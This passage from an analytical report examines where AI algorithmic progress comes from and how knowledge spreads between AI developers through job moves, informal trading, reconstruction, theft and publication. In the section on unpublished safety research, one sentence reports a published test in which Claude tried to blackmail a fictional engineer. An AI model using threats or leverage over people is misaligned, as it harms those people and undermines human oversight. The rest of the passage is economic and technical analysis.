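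The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate, so its smooth curve is not evidence that progress was gradual. One huge advance in 2017 or a hundred small ones spread over the decade could produce a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the benefit of scale varied, and these predicted the performance of other models almost as well.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual advances behind the 22,000-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that the earlier estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They trained small transformers, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components made less than a twofold difference.

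The improvements also overlapped. Together they made the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of network most language models used before 2017. Multiplying their separate gains gives a factor of 21.7. A developer with ten small secret improvements may therefore get even less from them than their separate gains suggest.

The researchers next trained both kinds of network at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a fairly high level of error to 29-fold at a lower one, which takes more compute to reach. Four later changes to the transformer, by contrast, gave roughly the same proportional gain at every size.

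Gundlach and colleagues found one other change whose benefit depended on scale. In 2020 an influential paper advised developers to put most of their extra compute into bigger models and less into more data. A 2022 study, known for its model Chinchilla, found that developers should increase both in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction, then extended all their results to the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2023.

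| Change | Reduction in compute needed | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

The reductions multiply together, so the shares use a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling counts equally. On this scale, two changes supplied 88 per cent of the gain. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. Better data, many small innovations that the researchers did not test, or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

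The main weakness is the extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to training runs of about 10²² calculations. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to small errors in estimating how fast LSTMs improve with scale, and a more careful search for LSTM settings might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25 per cent, the two large changes still accounted for most of the gain. The exact numbers are doubtful, but the conclusion that a few ideas mattered far more than the rest is fairly robust for the period up to 2023.

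The researchers describe progress as long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of design. But even a large idea can deliver its benefits slowly. The transformer, introduced in 2017, became more valuable with every increase in compute, and notable models used about 4.1 times as much compute each year. One idea could therefore produce years of apparently steady progress, which would explain why a smooth equation fitted the record so well.

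Ideas that work best at large scale help the richest developers most. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone training very small models would have gained only about twentyfold from all this algorithmic progress, compared with thousands of times at the frontier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also accepts that algorithmic progress has favoured large scales. It considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only for developers with enough training compute to use them, so a small laboratory could gain very little from its own brilliant discovery.

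Such ideas are also hard to recognise. An improvement that would matter greatly in a huge training run may look modest in a small-scale test, or even make a small model worse. Its discoverers might publish or drop it before anyone knows how valuable it is.

### Smooth totals and uneven abilities

The analysis by Gundlach and colleagues covers progress only up to 2023, before reasoning models arrived. They cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times more compute in the main stage of training, though reasoning models cost considerably more to run. At their usual pace, improvements in algorithms would have taken more than two years to save that much compute.

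Despite its size, this step appears in the Epoch Capabilities Index as a faster rise in the best score, now about 14 points a year, rather than a vertical jump. This is probably because developers spread the gains over several generations of models as they learned to train them for reasoning. AI Impacts found similar accelerations in older technologies. After physicists discovered a new class of superconductors in the 1980s, the highest known temperature at which any material superconducts began rising by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41.

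Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026, showed a clearer jump in one ability, cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into its own index. Most of these tests measure whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months.

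Seven months is much smaller than the jumps that AI Impacts counted, but it is more than twice the roughly three months by which the best open-weight model trails the leading US models. GPT-5.5 was also above the trend, so part of the advance was probably not exclusive to Anthropic. The two intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's own contribution is uncertain. Some observers doubted that there had been a jump at all, because an early version of Mythos Preview had scored close to GPT-5.5 and several older tests were too easy to separate the two models.

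AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw the same change in a different measure, the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and the institute could not tell whether a faster trend had begun.

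Mythos Preview was less clearly a large advance in finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations reported 142 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May 262 per cent more. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they were also searching much harder, which can raise the count even if the technology has changed little. The new model found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws.

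Whether Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance in general capability may also depend on which models it is compared with. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that the writer Ramez Naam calculated that the model broke the trend of Anthropic's earlier models but not the trend across all developers. Anthropic had usually been well behind OpenAI on the index and had now moved narrowly ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the calculation was meaningful.

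A general score can rise smoothly even when one ability advances in a large step. If an index gives equal weight to ten abilities and one of them suddenly advances by an extra year, the index moves ahead by only 1.2 months, which would be easy to miss given measurement error. A jump in one kind of test also has a limited effect on the Epoch Capabilities Index, although that index is not a simple average.

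Whether progress is gradual therefore depends on what is measured. General capability has improved fairly gradually since 2024, while the ability to attack software has improved less evenly, and the ideas behind both may arrive less evenly still. Two developers with equal general scores can be half a year apart in a particular skill. If that skill is breaking into computers, the gap could matter more to a government than the general score.

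## How technical knowledge passes from one developer to another

How long a developer stays half a year ahead in some skill depends partly on how fast its rivals learn its methods. Economists have measured how quickly such knowledge spreads in older industries. The American economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic figures in 1985, using data from 100 US firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally learned the details of how the new product or process worked within about a year.

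Copying an innovation takes longer than learning about it. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked firms in about 130 American industries how long they would need to duplicate a competitor's innovation. For a major unpatented new process, the typical answer in 84 of 129 industries was one to three years. For an ordinary unpatented new product, the typical answer was most often six months to a year. In most industries, firms also thought that no more than five firms could copy a major innovation.

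Imitators usually save time and money. *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews Mansfield's study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitators spent 65 per cent as much money as the innovator and took 70 per cent as long. Both figures varied widely between products, and for about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original work. This was often because the innovator had learned things from long experience with related products that its patents did not reveal.

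Learning about a project early can help a rival as much as learning its details. Suppose a firm spends two years on a product and a rival can imitate it in 70 per cent of that time, or about 17 months. If the rival starts on the day of release, it will be about 17 months behind. If it hears of the project and starts a year earlier, working equally fast, it will be only about five months behind.

Citations suggest a slower spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* reports that the most common delay between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. But a citation appears only after the second firm has done its own work and written it up, so these figures include much more than the time the firm took to hear of the idea.

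Levin and colleagues also asked how well different ways of learning about a rival's technology worked, on a scale from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

| Way of learning | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Doing independent research | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Licensing the technology | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Taking the product apart | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
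| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Reading patents | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Talking with the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

A training method is a process, and customers see only the resulting model, so the middle column is closer to an AI developer's position. But industries differed a good deal. In one group of 43 industries, hiring a rival's researchers scored highest as a way to learn about a new process, averaging 5.1, and conversation came second.

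### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers who move to a competitor take technical ideas with them. Helen Toner, who leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told US senators that an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long, and perhaps only one. She said such secrets frequently travel between companies and countries in researchers' heads (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

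The other kind is tacit knowledge, the skill people gain from experience and can't fully write down. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, used it to explain why technology firms still cluster even though anyone can read about a discovery online. Skill moves best with the person who has it, while a written description costs the same to send anywhere.

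Gilson, a law professor, compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Engineers in California often changed employers or founded companies, while those around Boston tended to stay with their employers. An earlier study by AnnaLee Saxenian had attributed the difference to business culture. Gilson thought the law had helped shape that culture. Massachusetts enforced non-compete agreements, in which employees promise not to join or start a competitor for some time after they leave. California did not, because of a rule from the 1870s, when the new state was trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal system.

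The rule also solved a problem that firms could not easily have solved themselves. Each wanted to keep its own engineers while hiring everyone else's. Because none could enforce a non-compete, all of them lost some secrets and gained others, and Gilson believed the region benefited overall.

A comparison of two regions can't separate the effect of the law from the effects of their other differences. The Cato Institute, a think tank, cites a finding that men in California's computer industry were 56 per cent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. That fits Gilson's account, but a comparison with computer workers in states that enforce non-competes would be more useful. Gilson doubted that other states could repeat California's success by copying its rule, because weaker protection also gives firms less reason to innovate.

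Even in California, departing employees must keep their old employer's trade secrets. Gilson worried about the legal doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which assumes that people in certain new jobs can't avoid using those secrets. If courts applied it widely, they could block job moves much as a non-compete does.

Job moves can spread an insight quickly, since a new employee can explain it in the first week. The new employer may still lack the code, the data and the employee's former colleagues who made it work.

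Researchers who change jobs can take knowledge to the leading developers as well as to their followers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that researchers have gone from OpenAI to the smaller French developer Mistral, but many also leave universities for companies with far more compute. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the American salaries are still about twice as high. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to institutions in the United States stay there. The leaders can therefore gain knowledge by hiring their followers' researchers more easily than the followers can by hiring theirs.

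### Favours between competitors

Engineers also exchange knowledge without changing jobs, sometimes with their employers' approval. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988), Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at 11 American minimills, which make steel from scrap. He reports that ten of the firms routinely traded technical know-how, in some cases with direct competitors, and that some even trained a competitor's workers free of charge. The eleventh, Quanex, was included because other firms had named it as an exception. It barred visitors and said it had nothing to learn from the rest.

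Engineers traded information through personal favours. An engineer with a problem would phone an acquaintance at another firm, who would help if the information was useful but not vital and the caller seemed likely to be able to return the favour. Nobody kept a record of these favours, but managers were clear that they expected something in return.

Von Hippel used a simple model to explain when such trading pays. Let *R* be the profit a firm makes from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and Δ*R* the extra profit from keeping it from that partner. Two firms start with one secret each. If neither shares, each makes *R* + Δ*R*. If both share, each has two pieces of know-how and makes 2*R*. Sharing is better for both when

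2*R* > *R* + Δ*R*, or *R* > Δ*R*.

A firm could do better still by taking its partner's secret and giving nothing, which would earn it 2*R* + Δ*R* and leave the partner with *R*. Trading therefore depends on both sides expecting to need each other again.

Aerospace engineers behaved as the model predicts. They told von Hippel's team that they normally shared most know-how freely, but stopped when a competition for a large government contract approached and started again once it was over. Near the deadline, a rival had no time to solve the problem independently, so a solution that only one firm had was temporarily worth much more.

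His interviews also include a minimill that regretted a leak. It was the only one able to roll a particular steel shape, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. Then its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

Researchers at competing AI developers gossip too, according to Epoch AI. If von Hippel's model applies to them, they should share fixes for common problems fairly freely and withhold anything that might decide whose next AI model is best. Conversation would then spread many small improvements and few large ones, and would spread them more slowly as competition increased.

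Some industries have gone further and shared their results with everyone. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described one such case, in the Cleveland district of England, and called it collective invention. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) recounts that ironmakers there told competitors how they had built their furnaces and how well these performed. Between 1850 and 1875 the district's furnaces became steadily taller and the air blown into them hotter. These small steps together cut fuel use and costs.

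Allen could not fully explain why firms would help newcomers to compete with them. Von Hippel suspected that the firms published only what was no longer worth trading and kept the rest for partners who could offer something in return. The records would not show what they held back. AI developers that publish detailed technical reports may also be withholding their more valuable knowledge, although developers improved the Muon optimizer openly, much as firms improved the Cleveland furnaces.

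### Rebuilding an advance from the outside

A follower may also work backwards from a finished system. AlphaFold 2, a program from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. DeepMind revealed its results at a prediction contest in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021. The same day, a small academic team published a similar program, RoseTTAFold, which had taken them seven months.

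The academics who built RoseTTAFold knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design, including that it went directly from related protein sequences to a structure and that it used attention, the central mechanism of the transformer. They did not know the exact architecture, the training tricks or how DeepMind measured error during training. Their copy was good but clearly weaker. Epoch AI gives average scores of about 80 per cent for RoseTTAFold and 90 per cent for AlphaFold 2 on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one. RoseTTAFold used only about half as much training compute, so missing know-how may not explain the whole difference.

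Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024, and several developers had their own within months, including DeepSeek, which published R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of the training compute of o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess. Epoch also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. Developers still have to turn a working method into a finished model, and OpenAI had probably completed o1 well before announcing it, so its full lead was longer than these intervals suggest.

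Followers in both cases benefited from learning that it could be done. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and others broke soon after. Suppose a research project would cost $50 million and bring in $200 million if it worked. With a 10 per cent chance of success, its expected return is $20 million, so a sensible firm leaves it alone. If a competitor's success raises that chance to 80 per cent, the expected return is $160 million, and the firm will move people and compute to the project at once, even though all it has learned about the method is that one exists.

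Even without releasing anything, a developer can reveal to others that an advance is achievable, unless it keeps its success entirely secret. Anthropic's competitors could not study Mythos Preview, for example, but they learned from its announcement that a large gain in hacking ability was possible.

Some insights are much easier to reconstruct than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that outsiders easily noticed the idea of a reasoning model and worked backwards from it, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign in the finished model. AlphaFold 2 and o1 show that reconstruction can take only months, but they are famous partly because others reproduced them so quickly, so they give little idea of how often reconstruction fails.

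### Theft and the cost of preventing it

Thieves have taken secrets from leading AI companies. Toner testified that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding of taking large amounts of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips, while he worked at the company. It was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Around the beginning of April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to several leading developers.

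The value of stolen technology depends on what else the thief has. Chip designs have limited use without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which belong to the Taiwanese company TSMC, but stolen training data can be useful almost immediately to anyone able to train a large model. Toner also cautions against explaining Chinese progress by theft alone, since Chinese researchers are "genuinely innovative".

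Insights are harder to guard than a model's weights. A company can keep the weights on a few secure servers, and a thief must then get several terabytes out unnoticed. An insight may exist in code, documents, messages and dozens of people's memories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways in which insights could leak, from computer intrusion to compromised suppliers. The experts worried most about people, including employees who say too much in casual conversation or at a conference. They judged that even amateurs could exploit several of the weaknesses, mainly because these depend on mistakes by the company and require little skill.

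The RAND study sets out five levels of protection, each for a stronger kind of attacker than the last. The main defence it describes is the compartment, a group of people and systems that holds one body of knowledge and keeps it from everyone else in the company.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Separation of knowledge | Burden on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | No special compartments | Very small |
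| 2 | Professional hackers with up to $10,000 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with those who need it | Small |
| 3 | Criminal groups with up to $1 million, and insiders | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people | Noticeable limits on devices and collaboration |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups with up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments | Strict travel rules, and remote work only from approved places |
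| 5 | The most capable states, spending up to $1 billion | Isolated sites, and nobody works across the top compartments | No remote work on protected insights, and housing on site |

Each budget covers a single operation. Even level 5 means only that a company could plausibly claim to stop most of the attacks in question. Companies could take years to reach levels 4 and 5, and may need government help.

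Restricting information to separate teams is difficult in AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Rules that stop any one insider from learning everything also stop honest colleagues from noticing that two discoveries fit together. A coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase might also reveal one team's secrets to another.

The experts largely agreed on the first two levels, but not on whether the stricter ones were worth their drawbacks. A rough calculation shows why this is hard to settle. If compartments slow a company's research by 10 per cent, it loses 1.2 months of progress every year. The company gains only if secrecy adds more than that to its lead, which is more likely with one very large secret than with several small ones. But the most valuable insights are not necessarily the easiest to protect.

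### The work that copying leaves

Epoch AI considered copying the leaders' innovations as one of three ways in which a developer with a tenth of their compute might keep up. The others are to innovate faster than the leaders and to train on the outputs of their models. Epoch AI doubted that copying could make up for the difference in compute, partly because leading companies also pick up their followers' ideas by reading academic papers and studying open models. Many leading companies are also based in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they can learn from one another more easily than a distant competitor can.

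Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That is a substantial gain from other firms' work, but Epoch AI thought it far too small to offset a tenfold shortage of compute. It acknowledged that market value and AI capability are not directly comparable.

Followers also have to find out which version of an idea works with their own data and model design. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so learning from others has not removed the need to experiment. Followers then have to train their own model. Epoch AI assumes that this takes three months, during which the leaders continue to improve.

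These objections are convincing about compute, but copying can still keep a lead short. The length of the lead depends largely on when a follower learns of the advance. A follower that has to reconstruct it can rarely begin before the leader shows or announces something. A follower that hears of it earlier, from a new employee or an acquaintance, can run its experiments and perhaps start training while the leader is still preparing its release.

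## What published research and universities contribute

Most of the basic techniques in today's models come from published research, which followers can learn from without a leak or a new employee. However, the leading companies now publish more selectively.

### Where well-known techniques came from

The table lists eleven techniques, the organisations that published them, and examples of other developers that have reported using each one.

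| Technique | What it does | Published by | Year | Later users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Lets a model weigh parts of its input by relevance | University of Montreal and Jacobs University Bremen | 2014 | Google |
| AdamW | Adjusts a model's parameters during training | University of Freiburg | 2017 | Meta, DeepSeek |
| Transformer | Builds a whole network around attention | Google | 2017 | OpenAI |
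| Mixture-of-experts layers | Use only a few parts of the model for each token | MIT and University of Toronto; large-scale version by Google | 1991; 2017 | Mistral, DeepSeek |
| Learning from human preferences | Trains a model on people's choices between answers | OpenAI and DeepMind | 2017 | Anthropic, Meta |
| Scaling laws | Predict how error falls with more parameters, data and compute | OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University | 2020 | DeepMind, DeepSeek |
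| Rotary position embedding | Tells the model where each token stands in the text | Zhuiyi Technology | 2021 | Google, Meta |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less traffic to slow memory | Stanford University and University at Buffalo | 2022 | Mistral |
| Direct preference optimisation | Learns from people's choices without a separate reward model | Stanford University | 2023 | Meta, Alibaba |
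| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses what a model must remember about earlier text | DeepSeek | 2024 | Moonshot |
| GRPO | Rewards answers that beat the model's other attempts | DeepSeek, with Tsinghua and Peking universities | 2024 | Alibaba, Mistral |

Academic groups published attention, AdamW, FlashAttention, direct preference optimisation and the first version of mixture-of-experts. Companies published most of the rest, some of them with academic co-authors. Smaller companies also contribute. Google and Meta both adopted a method from Zhuiyi, a little-known Chinese firm.

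GRPO shows how such contributions build on one another. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries something and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Ronald Williams of Northeastern University published a basic version for neural networks in 1992. OpenAI published a more stable one in 2017, but it needs a second network to estimate how well the model ought to do. DeepSeek and its academic partners removed the second network. They had the model answer each question several times and compared the answers with one another. If answer *i* earns a reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

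*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Alibaba used GRPO for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

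Companies also published the two changes that Gundlach and colleagues credited with most of the algorithmic gain up to 2023. Google published the transformer, and its subsidiary DeepMind published a better balance between model size and data. Any developer with enough compute could use both.

The table lists only successes that their inventors chose to publish, so it leaves out any valuable techniques that were kept secret. Its dates are publication dates, and somebody may have used a method privately before then. Most of the later users are companies that describe their models in some detail. OpenAI, by contrast, confirmed in its 2023 report on GPT-4 that the model was a transformer trained partly on human feedback, but left out its size, data and training method. The table is therefore good evidence that followers build on public ideas, but for the three leading US companies it is evidence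 only about the foundations of their models.

### What companies publish now

For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, reported that after the release of ChatGPT, leading companies were asking employees to keep their results secret, and some no longer let them publish at all. Google revealed little about how its Gemini models worked. Anthropic said it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings about capabilities. Meta, the main exception, still published its research and released the weights of its Llama models.

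Google DeepMind tightened its rules on publishing research in 2025. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and to the wider research community.

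If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, a developer that learned of every new technique six months late would need roughly 1.7 times as much compute to keep up. DeepMind's embargo has a much smaller effect, because it covers only some papers from one company and rivals may discover the same techniques independently.

A company that restricts publication can also lose researchers. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, which tracked 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten firms. DeepMind hired about twelve for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggested that the publication rules had weakened DeepMind's appeal. However, 25 per cent of the people who left in the latest twelve months went to Anthropic and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Both companies keep much of their own work secret,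 so a wish to publish can't have been the main reason for many of those moves. Staff also mentioned money, low morale and Google's growing emphasis on products.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure, such as whether a company says how much compute it used or where its data came from. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

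Some of this fall may be due to changes in the index, which had new questions and new companies in 2025. But companies that the index had covered before also did worse. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5. Some companies clearly stopped disclosing things. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, revealed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it was still among the top three.

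The index is a poor measure of how freely companies share ideas, because only a few of its questions concern training methods or model design. Most deal with matters such as data, energy, risks and users, and a developer can publish a good method without disclosing the data it used. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 points, although all three had released the weights of their main models and DeepSeek had also described its techniques at length.

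Conference papers, by contrast, have become more open. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. Among the papers that reported experiments, the share that provided code and used open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent. Formal checklists don't seem to have caused the improvement, which began before the conferences introduced them.

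Code makes a paper much more useful to a follower. In an earlier test that Coakley and colleagues cite, researchers reproduced the results of six out of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five out of fifteen that shared data alone. Coakley and colleagues applied these rates to the papers of 2024, of which 64 per cent shared both and 27 per cent only data:

0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 ≈ 0.64.

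Other researchers could reproduce an estimated 64 per cent or so of the experimental papers, compared with 28 per cent in 2014. The estimate is very rough because the two rates are based on only 22 papers.

The share of papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Yet since 2018, industry papers have generally documented their experiments more thoroughly than academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an advantage, so they lose nothing by including the code. This would explain how the literature became more open while the leading companies became more secretive. The explanation is difficult to test because outsiders cannot compare the published work with what the companies held back.

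Companies can write more papers even as their share of the total falls. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) counts preprints, the versions of papers that researchers post online before peer review. It estimates that AI preprints written only by people in industry increased by about 105 per cent from 2023 to 2024 and by a further 20 per cent in 2025, to roughly two and a half times the 2023 number. These figures include an adjustment for papers whose authors' employers were unclear.

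Companies' papers also attract a disproportionate amount of attention. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry funded less than 2 per cent of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11 per cent in 2020. The share has since fallen by about a seventh, but other researchers have engaged with these papers more. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites an earlier study in which papers from industry teams were more likely to be highly cited and to present record-setting models. Companies therefore still contribute a lot to public research, but they now share less about their best current models.

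### Safety research that stays inside companies

Some of the unpublished work is about safety. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of the company's safety work was unpublished and that OpenAI should release more of it. Nolan writes that DeepMind's new rules made it harder for researchers to publish papers that might expose weaknesses in its products.

Companies can have ordinary reasons not to publish their findings. Writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on the next problem, and publishing can bring bad publicity. In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail a fictional engineer, and many of the headlines that followed were hostile. A rival that had found the same behaviour and not published it would have avoided those headlines.

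Safety research can also help competitors build better products. Learning from human preferences began partly as a way to make AI follow human wishes, and it later helped turn language models into useful chatbots. A company that withholds every result with commercial value would therefore withhold some safety methods too, and other developers would have to repeat the work or do without it. Nobody outside the companies knows how much safety research they withhold, though all three leading US developers have published important safety work.

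### What universities lack and what they still do

Universities lack compute more than anything else. In 2024 Daniel Zhang of Stanford's institute for AI told Albergotti that Stanford researchers often complained of having too little for a doctoral thesis, although Stanford is wealthier than most universities. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a strong correlation between access to specialised hardware and participation in the leading AI conferences. Researchers at poorer universities often depend on older models or on free services with usage limits. Richer universities have other advantages, so hardware may not explain the whole difference in participation.

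Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable AI models that Stanford's AI Index counted for 2024, up from about 60 per cent for 2023.

In some industries, universities can contribute without doing the most expensive work. Neil Thompson, a researcher at MIT, told the university's business school, MIT Sloan, that academics can identify new drug targets at a reasonable cost, and companies can then pay for the clinical trials. He thinks AI is harder to divide this way because a new function for a system like ChatGPT has to be built on the whole existing model. Open-weight models ease this problem because researchers can modify a model they could not have afforded to train.

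Universities also lose people to companies, especially promising young researchers. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a 2025 analysis of nearly seven million papers. The analysis estimated that highly cited AI researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This estimate compares two extreme groups and doesn't include the proportion of either group that left. For example, if one in 2,000 veterans moved each year, one in 20 of the highly cited younger researchers would move.

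Academic researchers still do well at problems where insight can replace large experiments. FlashAttention, for example, came from noticing that graphics chips spent much of their time moving numbers between fast and slow memory. It splits the attention calculation into blocks that fit in the fast memory, which saves time without changing the result. A small group could show that this worked on a few chips, and the method remained useful on thousands. Direct preference optimisation also needed more mathematics than compute. Developers had been training one model to predict which answers people prefer and then using it to train another. A Stanford group proved that they could train the second model directly on people's choices. Small groups are at a disadvantage with ideas that help only in very large models.

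Universities can also develop ideas that companies have neglected. Albergotti gives the example of a simpler kind of computer processor, which IBM conceived in 1975 but set aside because it had no business use. Berkeley researchers took up the idea five years later with government money, and processors of this type now run nearly every smartphone. Universities also check what companies say about themselves. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, for instance, led the work on the transparency index.

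### Fully open models

A few organisations release everything needed to study how a model was made. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It published the weights, the training data, the code and many intermediate versions saved during training. Apertus, the Swiss public model that Mozilla praised for its openness, came from two technical universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It was released in September 2025 with up to 70 billion parameters, after training on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages.

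Outsiders can search a model's published training data to check whether it contains the questions in a test. Suppose a fifth of the questions were in the data, and the model gets all of these right but only half of the others. It will score 60 per cent, although 50 per cent is a better measure of how it handles new questions. Wan and colleagues found that no company in their index adequately disclosed the overlap between test questions and training data for its main model. Anyone can check for this overlap in Olmo 3 or Apertus.

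Complete releases also allow better experiments. A researcher can retrain a small version without one source of data and see which abilities suffer. The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 show when in training an ability or a fault first appeared. The Allen Institute also offers a tool that finds passages in the training data matching a model's answer, which can help show whether the model is repeating text from that data. The makers of Apertus said that they had respected websites' requests to be left out of AI training, and outsiders can check this against the data.

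These models are much smaller than the leading ones. The largest version of Apertus has a fortieth as many parameters as the best open-weight model. Findings about the smaller models may not hold for frontier models, but other developers can use the recipes as a tested starting point.

### Whether public research still feeds the frontier

Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI start-up Imbue, told Albergotti in 2024 that most of the successful AI companies were building on work from Google or universities. Later developments partly support this. The Muon optimiser spread from a blog post to Moonshot and DeepSeek, and other companies have adopted techniques that DeepSeek published. The leading companies can read this work too, so they gain from it even when they publish little themselves.

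The opposing view is that public research increasingly records what leading companies already know. Reasoning models are the clearest example. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained o1, so DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 was new to most researchers, but OpenAI had a working method at least four months earlier. If the leaders usually make such discoveries first, publication helps followers but teaches the leaders little.

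Strong evidence supports the first view for the foundations of AI models and for developers outside the top three. The second view seems more convincing for recent advances in training, where the leading developers have more compute for experiments and stronger reasons to keep their methods secret. It is hard to be more exact, because a company that had secretly used something like Muon for years would have had no reason to say so when the blog post appeared.

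Companies could settle much of this by revealing, some years later, when they first used methods that others published. A similar disclosure has happened in cryptography. In 1976, American academics published the principle of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. In 1997, the British intelligence agency GCHQ revealed that its own mathematicians had discovered it in the early 1970s.

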